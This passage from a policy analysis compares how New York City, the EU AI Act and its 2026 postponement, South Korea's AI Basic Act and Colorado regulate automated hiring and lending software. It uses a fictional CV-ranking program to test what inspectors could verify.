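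Accounts differ on whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely tried it. The review of the 32 companies shows that DCWP could at least examine public documents without a complaint. It is harder to find out how much weight an employer gives to a ranking, because the company holds that information internally.

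### The agency's reply, and a new commissioner

Before the audit came out, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point carries little weight because DCWP had not looked at any employer that had published nothing. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, more use of the city's technical specialists, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.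 But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, so employers that had published nothing were no more likely to be caught than before.

Sam Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that it has named algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,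 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

New legislation has done less. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP with an online complaints portal. That might stop complaints from getting lost, but it would not help applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about.

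### Faults in the drafting

More staff and better procedures would have helped with the 32 companies. The problem of silent employers comes from the text of the law and the agency's rules, mainly because they let employers decide whether the law covers them. "You can sort of unilaterally opt out of it," the employment lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360. South Korea's law on high-impact AI also leaves the first judgement to companies.

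Wright and colleagues would extend the rule to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. An investigator would then only have to establish that the employer uses such a system. However, employers that barely glance at a score would have to pay for an audit too, and they would lose the incentive the present rule gives them to rely less on software. Still, a slightly overbroad rule that an inspector can check seems better than a precise one that depends on how a company describes its own decision-making.

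The city also has no list of the employers that use these tools. Employment agencies, by contrast, have to register, and DCWP (2026) announced in February that it had sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them in a single week. It could not do the same for employers that use hiring software because it doesn't know who they are. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers file their audits, in a standard format, in one public collection. That would make the audits easier to find but would still miss employers that file nothing. The city could require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short declaration that names the tool and states how much weight they give its output. A false declaration would be a breach that an inspector could prove.

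Relying on complaints makes both faults worse. DCWP's guide asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but the notice employers send doesn't have to name it, and someone who received no notice may not know that a tool was used. Job seekers also can't sue under the law themselves.

Connecticut has borrowed from the New York law, with some changes. From October 2027, employers there must give applicants a written notice that includes the tool's trade name, its purpose and the sources of its data (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). An applicant could at least identify the product in a complaint. But Connecticut requires no bias audit, and its duties apply only where the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers will again be able to argue that their tool's output is not.

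### The case for the law

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it has achieved something. Before it, few employers had any reason to pay an outsider to measure how their hiring software treated different groups. The law gave them one and created a market for firms that do this work. Timko and Schmidt's employer, the consultancy DCI, sells such audits. Illinois has since turned to independent audits for a different purpose, supervising frontier developers.

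The researchers expect most of the benefit to come from inside companies. An employer preparing for an audit has to find out which tools it uses, record whom they select and discuss whether it needs them. One company in the survey said it had stopped using such systems for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this made its hiring fairer, because the law does not require employers to audit the human recruiters who replace the software.

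## The EU's file on high-risk systems, and its postponement

New York requires employers to publish one set of figures about their hiring software. The EU's AI Act requires much more, mostly from the developer, who must document a high-risk system from the choice of training data to the plan for monitoring it after sale. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier. It postponed them until December 2027 for hiring software and the other uses listed in the Act.

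### The technical file

Developers must write the technical documentation before they sell a system and keep it up to date. Under the European Commission's amended *Article 11*, the file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for an authority to judge. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine headings.

The table fills in that list for CandidateRank, a fictional program that scores each CV from 0 to 100. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. Its developer has 60 staff and annual revenue of €10 million. The last column assumes that an inspector has the developer's data and a working copy of the program.

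| Annex IV heading | Entry in CandidateRank's file | What an inspector could verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, interface, instructions for use. "Ranks applicants for office jobs. Sold as an online service." | Nearly all of it, by opening the program and reading the sales material |
| 2. Development: design | "One model turns a CV into 300 features. Another predicts whether a recruiter would have invited the candidate. We removed names, photos and dates of birth." | Whether changing a name changes the score. The developer's reasons for the design rest on trust. |
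| 2. Development: training data | "400,000 applications to 30 employers, 2018–2024, labelled by whether the employer invited the candidate." | The number and type of records. What the developer discarded beforehand rests largely on trust. |
| 2. Development: tests | "On 20,000 CVs kept out of training, the program agreed with recruiters 84% of the time. It recommended 30% of men and 27% of women." | The figures, by running the test again. That no worse test exists rests on trust. |
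| 2. Development: planned changes and security | "We retrain every three months and hire someone to attack the system once a year." | The retraining, from version records; the security, by a fresh test |
| 3. Limits, risks and human oversight | "Less accurate for people with long career breaks. A recruiter must read each CV before rejecting it." | The accuracy. What recruiters really do rests on trust unless the inspector visits employers. |
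| 4. Choice of measures | "Agreement with recruiters is a suitable measure of accuracy." | Nothing, because this is a judgement. The inspector can only disagree with it. |
| 5. Risk management | A list of risks and the steps taken against each | Whether the steps exist. Whether the list is complete is harder to establish. |
| 6. Changes over time | "Version 3 stopped using postcodes." | The change, if the developer kept version 2 |
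| 7. Standards applied | "EN 18286 for quality management. Our own methods for the rest." | Whether the developer followed them. Whether its own methods are good enough is a judgement. |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that CandidateRank meets the Act's requirements | That someone signed it |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | "Every quarter we compare selection rates for men and women across our customers." | The quarterly results, if customers supply the data |

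A capable inspector could verify most of what this file contains about the program's behaviour, but would find it much harder to discover what the developer left out. Suppose the developer tested CandidateRank on ten sets of CVs and filed only the test with the smallest gap between men and women. Every figure in the file would be correct, but omitting the other nine tests would breach Annex IV, which requires "all test reports", dated and signed. To discover the breach, the inspector would have to search the developer's computing records or question its staff.

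The worst flaw in CandidateRank's file is easy to see. The program learned from recruiters' past choices, and the developer measures its accuracy by how often it repeats them. If those recruiters favoured men, a program that copied them would look accurate. Annex IV requires the developer to justify its choice of measure, but nothing in the Act specifies which measure suits hiring software or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

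Smaller companies can submit a shorter version of the file. Since the amendments, so can "small mid-caps", which Orrick defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Both groups must still cover every heading, on a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. CandidateRank's developer would easily qualify, although a 60-person company's program can score as many applicants as a much larger company's.

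### What employers, candidates and the public receive

The developer must keep the technical file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Employers get the instructions for use instead. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires these to cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm, the kind of input it needs and how people should oversee it. The warning about career breaks belongs in these instructions. The technical file must include the instructions, so an inspector can compare what the developer told the authority with what it told its customers.

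The Act sets minimum contents for automatic logs only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. CandidateRank might therefore log the date, the version and the score but not the CV. An inspector could then see that a candidate scored 38 but could not reproduce the result. Employers and developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a candidate who complains after eight months may find that the logs have been deleted.

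The public can see the system's entry in the EU database. For a hiring program, the entry includes its purpose, a short account of its data and logic, the countries where the developer sells it, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A researcher could read the warning about career breaks there without having to request it. Private employers, like the private banks in the loan example, don't have to register their use of the program.

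Employers that use a high-risk system on candidates must tell them so. According to the European Commission, an employer that uses such a system on its own workforce must also inform the affected employees and their representatives beforehand. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the notice should state the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation. They don't mention the product's name, so a candidate told only that "an AI system assesses applications" could not look up CandidateRank in the database. A requirement like Connecticut's to give the trade name would solve this at almost no cost.

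A fundamental rights impact assessment describes how an organisation will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm they might suffer and what the organisation will do if that happens. Public bodies, private operators of public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance must write one and send the results to the authority. A city council that uses CandidateRank to hire clerks would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses it to hire cashiers would not, even if the chain rejects far more people. The amendments let organisations reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR may already require.

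A rejected candidate can then ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86. This right will partly overlap with the GDPR rights that the Austrian credit case clarified, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It should help most where a recruiter makes the final decision and the employer can argue that the decision was not solely automated.

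### How authorities check the file

CandidateRank's developer would carry out its own conformity assessment. It would check its procedures, its technical file and the program against the Act's requirements, sign the declaration, attach the CE mark that EU law requires on many products, and register the system. It would have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, as the final text of the Digital Omnibus confirms. Legislators chose this approach, according to the Act's recitals, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with these risks. That was a fair description of the market in 2024, but under this approach nobody outside the company has to read CandidateRank's file before employers start using the program.

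National market surveillance authorities, which supervise the Act in each country, are responsible for reading the file. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The authorities can demand the full documentation and the training and test data, through remote access if necessary, and can see the source code as a last resort. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, but since the amendments they have to request them through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

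As an exception, the AI Office in Brussels supervises systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. This would include a hiring program that a large AI company built on its own model and sold. If CandidateRank runs on another company's language model, national authorities still supervise it.

Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and fines for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for small companies and small mid-caps. For CandidateRank's developer, the limits are €300,000 and €100,000.

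These amounts give a small company only a weak incentive to be honest. Suppose a truthful file would reveal a breach and bring the maximum fine of €300,000. If the developer hides the breach and the authority finds out, the developer could face both fines, €400,000 in all. Hiding the breach is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 75%. Authorities can strengthen the incentive by reducing fines for companies that admit a problem, since the Act requires them to take cooperation into account.

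Article 99, which sets these limits, does not mention the right to an explanation or the impact assessment. National law therefore has to set the penalty for an employer that ignores a rejected candidate's request for an explanation, and that penalty could be much higher in one country than in another. The AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises and can fine companies for breaching any provision that applies to them.

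### Developers who exempt themselves

Some developers can avoid most of these duties. Article 6(3) lets a developer treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. This can cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for someone else's assessment or improve work that a person has already completed. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout would probably qualify.

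CandidateRank would not qualify for the exemption, which is unavailable to any system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, for instance by predicting how well they will work. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) notes that systems for recruitment and credit assessment usually profile people in some way. The exemption is therefore narrower than New York's, where an employer can avoid the audit by giving the interview more weight than the score.

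A developer that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, give this assessment to the authority on request and register the system in the EU database. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have removed the duty to register. The final text kept it, on the grounds that registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, the entry no longer has to include a summary of why the developer considers the system exempt or a list of the countries where the developer sells it. The public will be able to see which ground for exemption a developer claims, such as that the system performs a narrow procedural task, but not the reasoning behind it.

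Even the shortened entry would have helped investigators in New York, who could not tell exempt employers from those breaking the law. An EU authority can search the list of exempt hiring systems for any described as ranking candidates and ask for the assessments. If it finds that a developer misclassified a system to escape the duties, it can fine the company.

But the register misses developers that never admit their systems are on the list of high-risk uses. Developers state a system's intended purpose in their instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could sell CandidateRank as a "document search tool" and file nothing. Osborne Clarke expects customers to provide some discipline by refusing to buy a system if they disagree with the developer's classification. A cautious bank may do that, but other employers might prefer the exempt product because it would spare them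 the notices and explanations too.

### Late standards and missing authorities

The Act states many of its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn these into methods that a developer can follow and an inspector can check. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write them, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a standard is voluntary, but authorities must presume that a developer that follows a listed one meets the requirements it covers.

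In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on the standards. They now skip the usual formal vote if a draft wins approval when national members and other interested parties comment on it. They called this exceptional and temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They will leave comments from that stage for the next version of the standard, so the first version may contain faults that people have already pointed out.

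The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "one of the first building blocks", with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CandidateRank's developer could use it to organise its testing, but a testing procedure does not determine whether recommending 30% of men and 27% of women is acceptable.

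Governments were late as well. Each country had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. However, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* concludes that member states complied with their duty to name authorities. The two counts partly measure different things, since a country can assign the work to dozens of existing regulators without finishing the arrangements for a contact point. CMS's figure averages more than 70 authorities per country, and few countries are likely to have that many teams able to rerun a developer's tests.

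Some countries were not ready when the Act's notice and labelling duties began to apply in August 2026. Denmark had not designated its national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), so Danes had no national body to complain to. The European Commission can take governments to court over such delays, and its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* mentions the formal infringement procedure as a possibility.

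The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk. The Commission missed that deadline, and on 19 May it published only drafts.

### From proposal to postponement

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to apply. Under the proposal, the duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products would have begun twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

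Parliament and the member states turned those outer limits into fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, and the Commission can't delay the duties by withholding its confirmation. But the duties can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
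| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but were still arguing about how the Act should apply to products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Cobalt. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the text was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. If it had entered into force a week later, the original duties would already have begun to apply.

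The postponement took about eight months from proposal to publication, while the AI Act had taken more than three years. Although delaying a duty is easier than writing one, EU legislators can evidently act quickly when a deadline approaches.

Formally, the new dates cover only the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of developers and deployers. They do not cover the right to an explanation (Article 86) or the duty to register, which are elsewhere in the Act. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply yet, so a candidate who cited Article 86 today would probably not obtain an explanation.

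### Was the delay justified?

The legislators argued that starting on time would have raised costs sharply while neither standards nor authorities were ready. CandidateRank's developer would have had to guess what level of accuracy counted as appropriate. Authorities in Madrid and Berlin might have disagreed about whether its answer was acceptable, and the company might have had to redo its tests when a standard appeared. Large companies can absorb that expense more easily than a firm of 60 people. Enforcement would also have been weak in countries with no authority in place to read the file.

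This is a good argument for postponing the requirements on accuracy, robustness and data quality, but a less persuasive one for postponing the documentation. Under Annex IV, developers that use no harmonised standard must describe their own methods in detail instead. A company does not need a standard to record where its training data came from or what its tests found. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, had produced a guide to writing the file, *Technical documentation guideline*, with worked examples.

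The argument is weaker still for the duties towards candidates. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell candidates that software will score their applications. Legislators could have kept the notice, the instructions for use and the database entry on the original schedule and postponed the rest. That would have given authorities a list of systems to prepare for and let researchers see what was on the market.

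The governments that approved the delay in the Council were partly responsible for it, since many had missed their own deadline for designating authorities. Another delay is possible. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but if they are late in 2027, companies will be able to make the same case again. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in November 2026.

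During the 16-month delay, employers can keep buying hiring software that has no file. If 40 companies each use CandidateRank to screen 1,000 applications a month, they will screen 640,000 applications in that time. The GDPR and discrimination law still protect those applicants, but they may never learn that software scored them.

The delay also permanently exempts more systems from the duties. The Act always exempted systems that were on the market before its high-risk rules applied, unless their design later changed significantly, so postponing the rules also postponed this cut-off. According to the Omnibus, selling a single unit before the cut-off exempts later units of the same type and model. A developer that sells one copy of CandidateRank by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers after that date without a technical file. The exemption appears to cover employers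 too, so people rejected by an older version may have no right under the Act to a notice or an explanation.

Many developers will lose this exemption as they improve their products, but it is unclear how soon. Software changes constantly, and the Act does not settle whether CandidateRank's quarterly retraining is a significant change. The recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the developer planned for in its original conformity assessment, but systems from before the cut-off never needed that assessment.

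Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old they are. Systems used by private employers have no such deadline, so an employer could still be using an unchanged version of CandidateRank years later.

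## South Korea's law on high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, while EU legislators were still negotiating the postponement of their own rules on high-risk AI. The Act makes "high-impact AI" a legal category, comparable to the EU's high-risk systems. South Korea let the Act's duties begin on time but suspended the penalties for at least a year, whereas the EU postponed its duties.

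Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the Act as the first general AI law in the world to apply in full. Much of it concerns promoting the industry, and lawmakers put that share at 80–90%, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT must both support AI companies and enforce the rules against them.

### Which systems count

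A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and someone uses it in one of ten fields. An English translation, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists them:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- healthcare services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
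- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- operation of vehicles and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

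The government can add fields by decree. A company's own industry does not affect whether it falls within a field. A lawyer's guide, 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, gives the example of a car-parts manufacturer that falls within the hiring field because it screens job applicants with AI.

The additional test of significant effect is harder to apply. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company should consider how many people a failure could harm, how badly and how often, and how much a person actually intervenes. The guidelines contrast a program that corrects typing errors in CVs with one that ranks candidates, where the ranking in practice determines who is rejected.

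According to Eichen, a lawyer who has analysed the guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. Approving whatever the software recommends does not count as review. This factor does not apply in every field. Whether a medical device is high-impact depends on how a separate law classifies it.

CandidateRank, the fictional hiring program, comes with an instruction that recruiters read each CV before rejecting it. A South Korean employer could argue that the program is not high-impact if its recruiters did so, but not if they read only the top 50. As in New York, whether the program is covered depends on what recruiters do inside the company, so an inspector would need evidence such as how long they keep each CV open and how often they depart from the ranking.

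The government interprets the category narrowly. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors. The article reports the government's view in January that no domestic service qualified, though cars that drive without human supervision might in future. The Act's definition does not mention full automation and gives hiring and loans as examples. If the government is right, the Act's heaviest duties applied to no domestic service when they came into force.

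### Checking and asking

Article 33 requires companies to make the first judgement themselves, by checking whether a system is high-impact before they offer it. The guide in 정 advises them to write down their reasons even when they decide that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked.

A company that is still unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry to confirm through an online form, attaching an overview of the service and the training data. A reply can take a long time, so the company has to allow for it when planning a launch. A help desk gives free advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact. According to Eichen, even the ministry's formal answer is only administrative guidance and does not bind a court. A court could therefore rule that a lender's system is high-impact after the ministry has said it is not.

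A company that considers itself exempt keeps its reasoning in its own files. Unlike in the EU, it does not have to register, so the ministry would first have to find out that its system exists.

### What the law requires

South Korean law divides the duties between developers and deployers. A deployer is a company that uses a developer's AI to provide AI products or services to users, and one company can be both. Eichen sets out the duties in detail, and *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, gives the sanctions.

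| Duty | What it involves | First sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The deployer tells users that the product or service relies on high-impact AI, for example on screen or in the contract | Fine |
| Risk management | Both companies identify, rate and reduce risks, under staff independent of the development team | Corrective order |
| Explanation | A plan for explaining results, the main criteria and the training data, as far as technically possible | Corrective order |
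| User protection | Testing and monitoring; a way for users to complain, object to a decision and seek compensation | Corrective order |
| Human oversight | Trained staff who can step in, and a means of stopping the system | Corrective order |
| Records | Documents showing all these measures, kept for five years and open to the ministry | Corrective order |

Companies must also publish the main points of their plans and the name of a responsible person, though they may leave out trade secrets. They only have to "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. As an incentive, public agencies give priority to products that have been assessed this way.

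A deployer that has not materially changed a system can adopt the developer's measures for risk, explanation and user protection. This spares a small company from repeating work it may not be able to do, but it also lets a weak explanation plan spread to all of the developer's customers.

### "As far as technically possible"

The qualifier covers an explanation of the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. It is most justified for explaining results, because of the inherent complexity Burrell described, though the CJEU allowed credit agencies no such exception.

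The case is weaker for the main criteria, because the developer usually chose what information the model receives and what it should predict. It is weaker still for training data, because summarising a dataset takes good records, and the guidelines already call for developers to document the data's format, size and selection criteria. The guidelines also call for built-in technical means of explanation, so a developer that skipped these steps could hardly attribute gaps in its explanation to the technology.

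Cost and secrecy are not technical obstacles either. But the phrase does not specify whether the test is what the company's own engineers can do or what the best specialists can do. It is also unclear whether a company may choose a model that nobody can explain and then use that choice as an excuse.

Suppose a lender says that its model combines thousands of small rules and that explaining a refusal is therefore impossible. An investigator could start with the lender's own engineering records. If its engineers worked out last spring why the model was scoring farmers too low, they have tools that can also shed light on one farmer's refusal. The investigator could then rerun a refused application, changing one fact at a time:

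| Change to the application | Score (600 needed) |
|---|---|
| None | 540 |
| Debts halved | 615 |
| Income 20% higher | 560 |
| Two more years in the same job | 545 |

The lender can now tell the applicant that, of these changes, only halving the debts would have been enough. Nobody had to understand the model's internals to work this out, so the claim of impossibility is wrong for this kind of explanation.

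The investigator could also train a simple points system on the same loans. If it predicted repayment correctly 88% of the time and the lender's model 89%, the ministry could argue that the lender had given up explainability to gain one percentage point of accuracy. A court might reply that the Act does not require lenders to use a particular model.

These tests work less well when a language model reads an applicant's letter. A letter has no short list of facts to change, and a slight rewording might change the score for no apparent reason. A company's claim would deserve more weight in that case, although the company could still disclose the criteria it gave the model.

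The wording creates another difficulty because it requires companies to draw up and carry out a plan. An inspector can easily show that a company has no plan, but it is harder to show that a plan is inadequate if it provides for giving each refused applicant one vague sentence. The inspector would have something definite to check if every refusal had to state at least one change that would have reversed the decision.

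### Users and the people affected

A rejected job applicant may have no right to an explanation, because the Act protects "users", meaning those who receive AI products or services, and the applicant has received neither. Park argues that the ministry used its decree and guidelines to shift protection from "affected persons" to users, including companies that buy AI from others. If an employer buys CandidateRank, the developer owes information to the employer, which already has lawyers and controls how recruiters use the program.

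Lending raises a similar problem. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that a bank that builds its own screening system provides customers with loans, not AI, so it might claim to be neither a developer nor a deployer and tell applicants nothing, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The notice duty also has an exception for AI that serves only a company's internal purposes. Kang said the law should exclude this reading, but did not say that banks are exempt. Eichen thinks the notice duty probably covers a company that uses high-impact AI to provide another service.

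Civil society groups object that the Act protects people too little and has few consequences for companies. Lee reports that the national human rights commission also warned that the unclear decree left gaps and loopholes. At the November seminar, a researcher from parliament's research service said the Act has too few provisions on compensation, but wanted the government to study the effects of any new rules before adding them.

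The government generally responds that the Act is a starting point. A deputy minister told reporters in January that it passed "because we needed a foundation", not because it was perfect. The presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments on who deserves protection, to correct the structural faults that Park describes.

### Orders before fines

The ministry can investigate when it learns of or suspects a breach, or when someone reports one, according to Shin & Kim. It therefore doesn't have to wait for complaints, which is mostly what New York's agency did. It can demand data, inspect companies and order them to correct a breach. According to the law firm Cooley, the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety.

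Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company is required to have one, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that never wrote a risk plan therefore faces no fine unless the ministry discovers the breach and orders a correction, and the company then disobeys. Until then, the company saves the cost of complying and risks little more than damage to its reputation.

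The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. For comparison, one of the thresholds at which a foreign company needs a local representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. For a company of that size:

30 million / 1 trillion = 0.00003, or 0.003% of annual revenue

A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won earns the maximum fine of 30 million won in about 16 minutes. The EU's limit for breaching the main high-risk duties is 3% of turnover, which for this company would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. A start-up with revenue of 300 million won could lose a tenth of its annual revenue under the Korean cap. The flat cap therefore puts the most pressure on the companies least able to afford a lawyer. Lee recommends higher penalties. Setting the cap as a share of revenue would also fix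 the imbalance between large and small companies.

During the grace period, the ministry conducts no investigations and imposes no fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers disagree about whether it can still issue corrective orders. Eichen writes that it can, while Shin & Kim count them among the suspended measures. The disagreement matters little in practice if the ministry is not investigating.

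### The first year

The ministry published guidelines on classification, companies' duties, impact assessments, generative AI and the most advanced models, but companies still had many questions. By late September, the help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). These were requests for advice, and it is unclear how many companies have sought formal confirmation or whether the ministry has confirmed any system as high-impact.

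Start-ups complain most about vague terms. In a survey of 101 of them, only 2% said they had a plan for complying and were preparing. The other 98% were not necessarily in breach, since many may offer nothing the Act covers. But founders who cannot tell whether "significant effect" includes their product have no obvious way to prepare. A law professor quoted by 조 wants the criteria set out in a statute or binding decree, because people can reasonably disagree about what is significant. The government has mainly pointed start-ups to the help desk and the grace period.

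Amendments have not yet addressed this problem. Changes that took effect in January and July mostly concerned support for the industry, public purchasing of AI and help for people who have difficulty using it. Members of parliament introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff after hiring, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A ministry study group has also drafted changes that would tidy up the Act's terminology while keeping regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, according to 박 (2026), *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*.

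The ministry began revising its high-impact guidelines in September. It aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period is also due to end in January, so companies could face fines for several months while the ministry is still rewriting the criteria.

For this reason, the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked on 8 December for a longer grace period. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) quotes a developer who feared having to rebuild a system designed around provisional rules. Officials had said in January that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions, but had not announced a decision when the federation made its request.

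Lee would phase in enforcement instead of extending the grace period for everyone. The ministry could begin with companies whose software refuses loans or job applications without human review. Those systems come closest to the government's narrow description of high-impact AI, and companies can tell applicants about them without a finished guideline.

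## Colorado's law on consequential decisions, and the legal challenges to state disclosure rules

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Its legislators postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before the state had enforced any of it. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires weaker notices to individuals and drops most of the paperwork that would have helped the attorney general check what companies were doing.

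xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over Colorado's law and over a Californian one, and the federal government has joined the Colorado case. Some of the arguments in these cases could be used against disclosure rules in any state.

### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome that result from using AI. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the law's other requirements, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care, which gave companies a reason to do the paperwork properly.

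Suppose a software company sells landlords a program that scores rental applicants. Colorado's law would have required the company to give each landlord a summary of the training data, the program's known limits, and a description of how it had tested the program for accuracy and bias. The law suggested model cards and dataset cards as formats, so these voluntary practices would have become a way to comply with it. The landlord would then have used the documents to write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a major change to the program. The company and the landlord would each have had to publish a statement on their websites about the kinds of high-risk system they sold or used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. Landlords with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the assessment and the public statement under certain conditions.

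Applicants would have received a notice before the decision. If the landlord refused them, they would also have received the principal reasons, including how much the program had contributed to the refusal and where its data came from.

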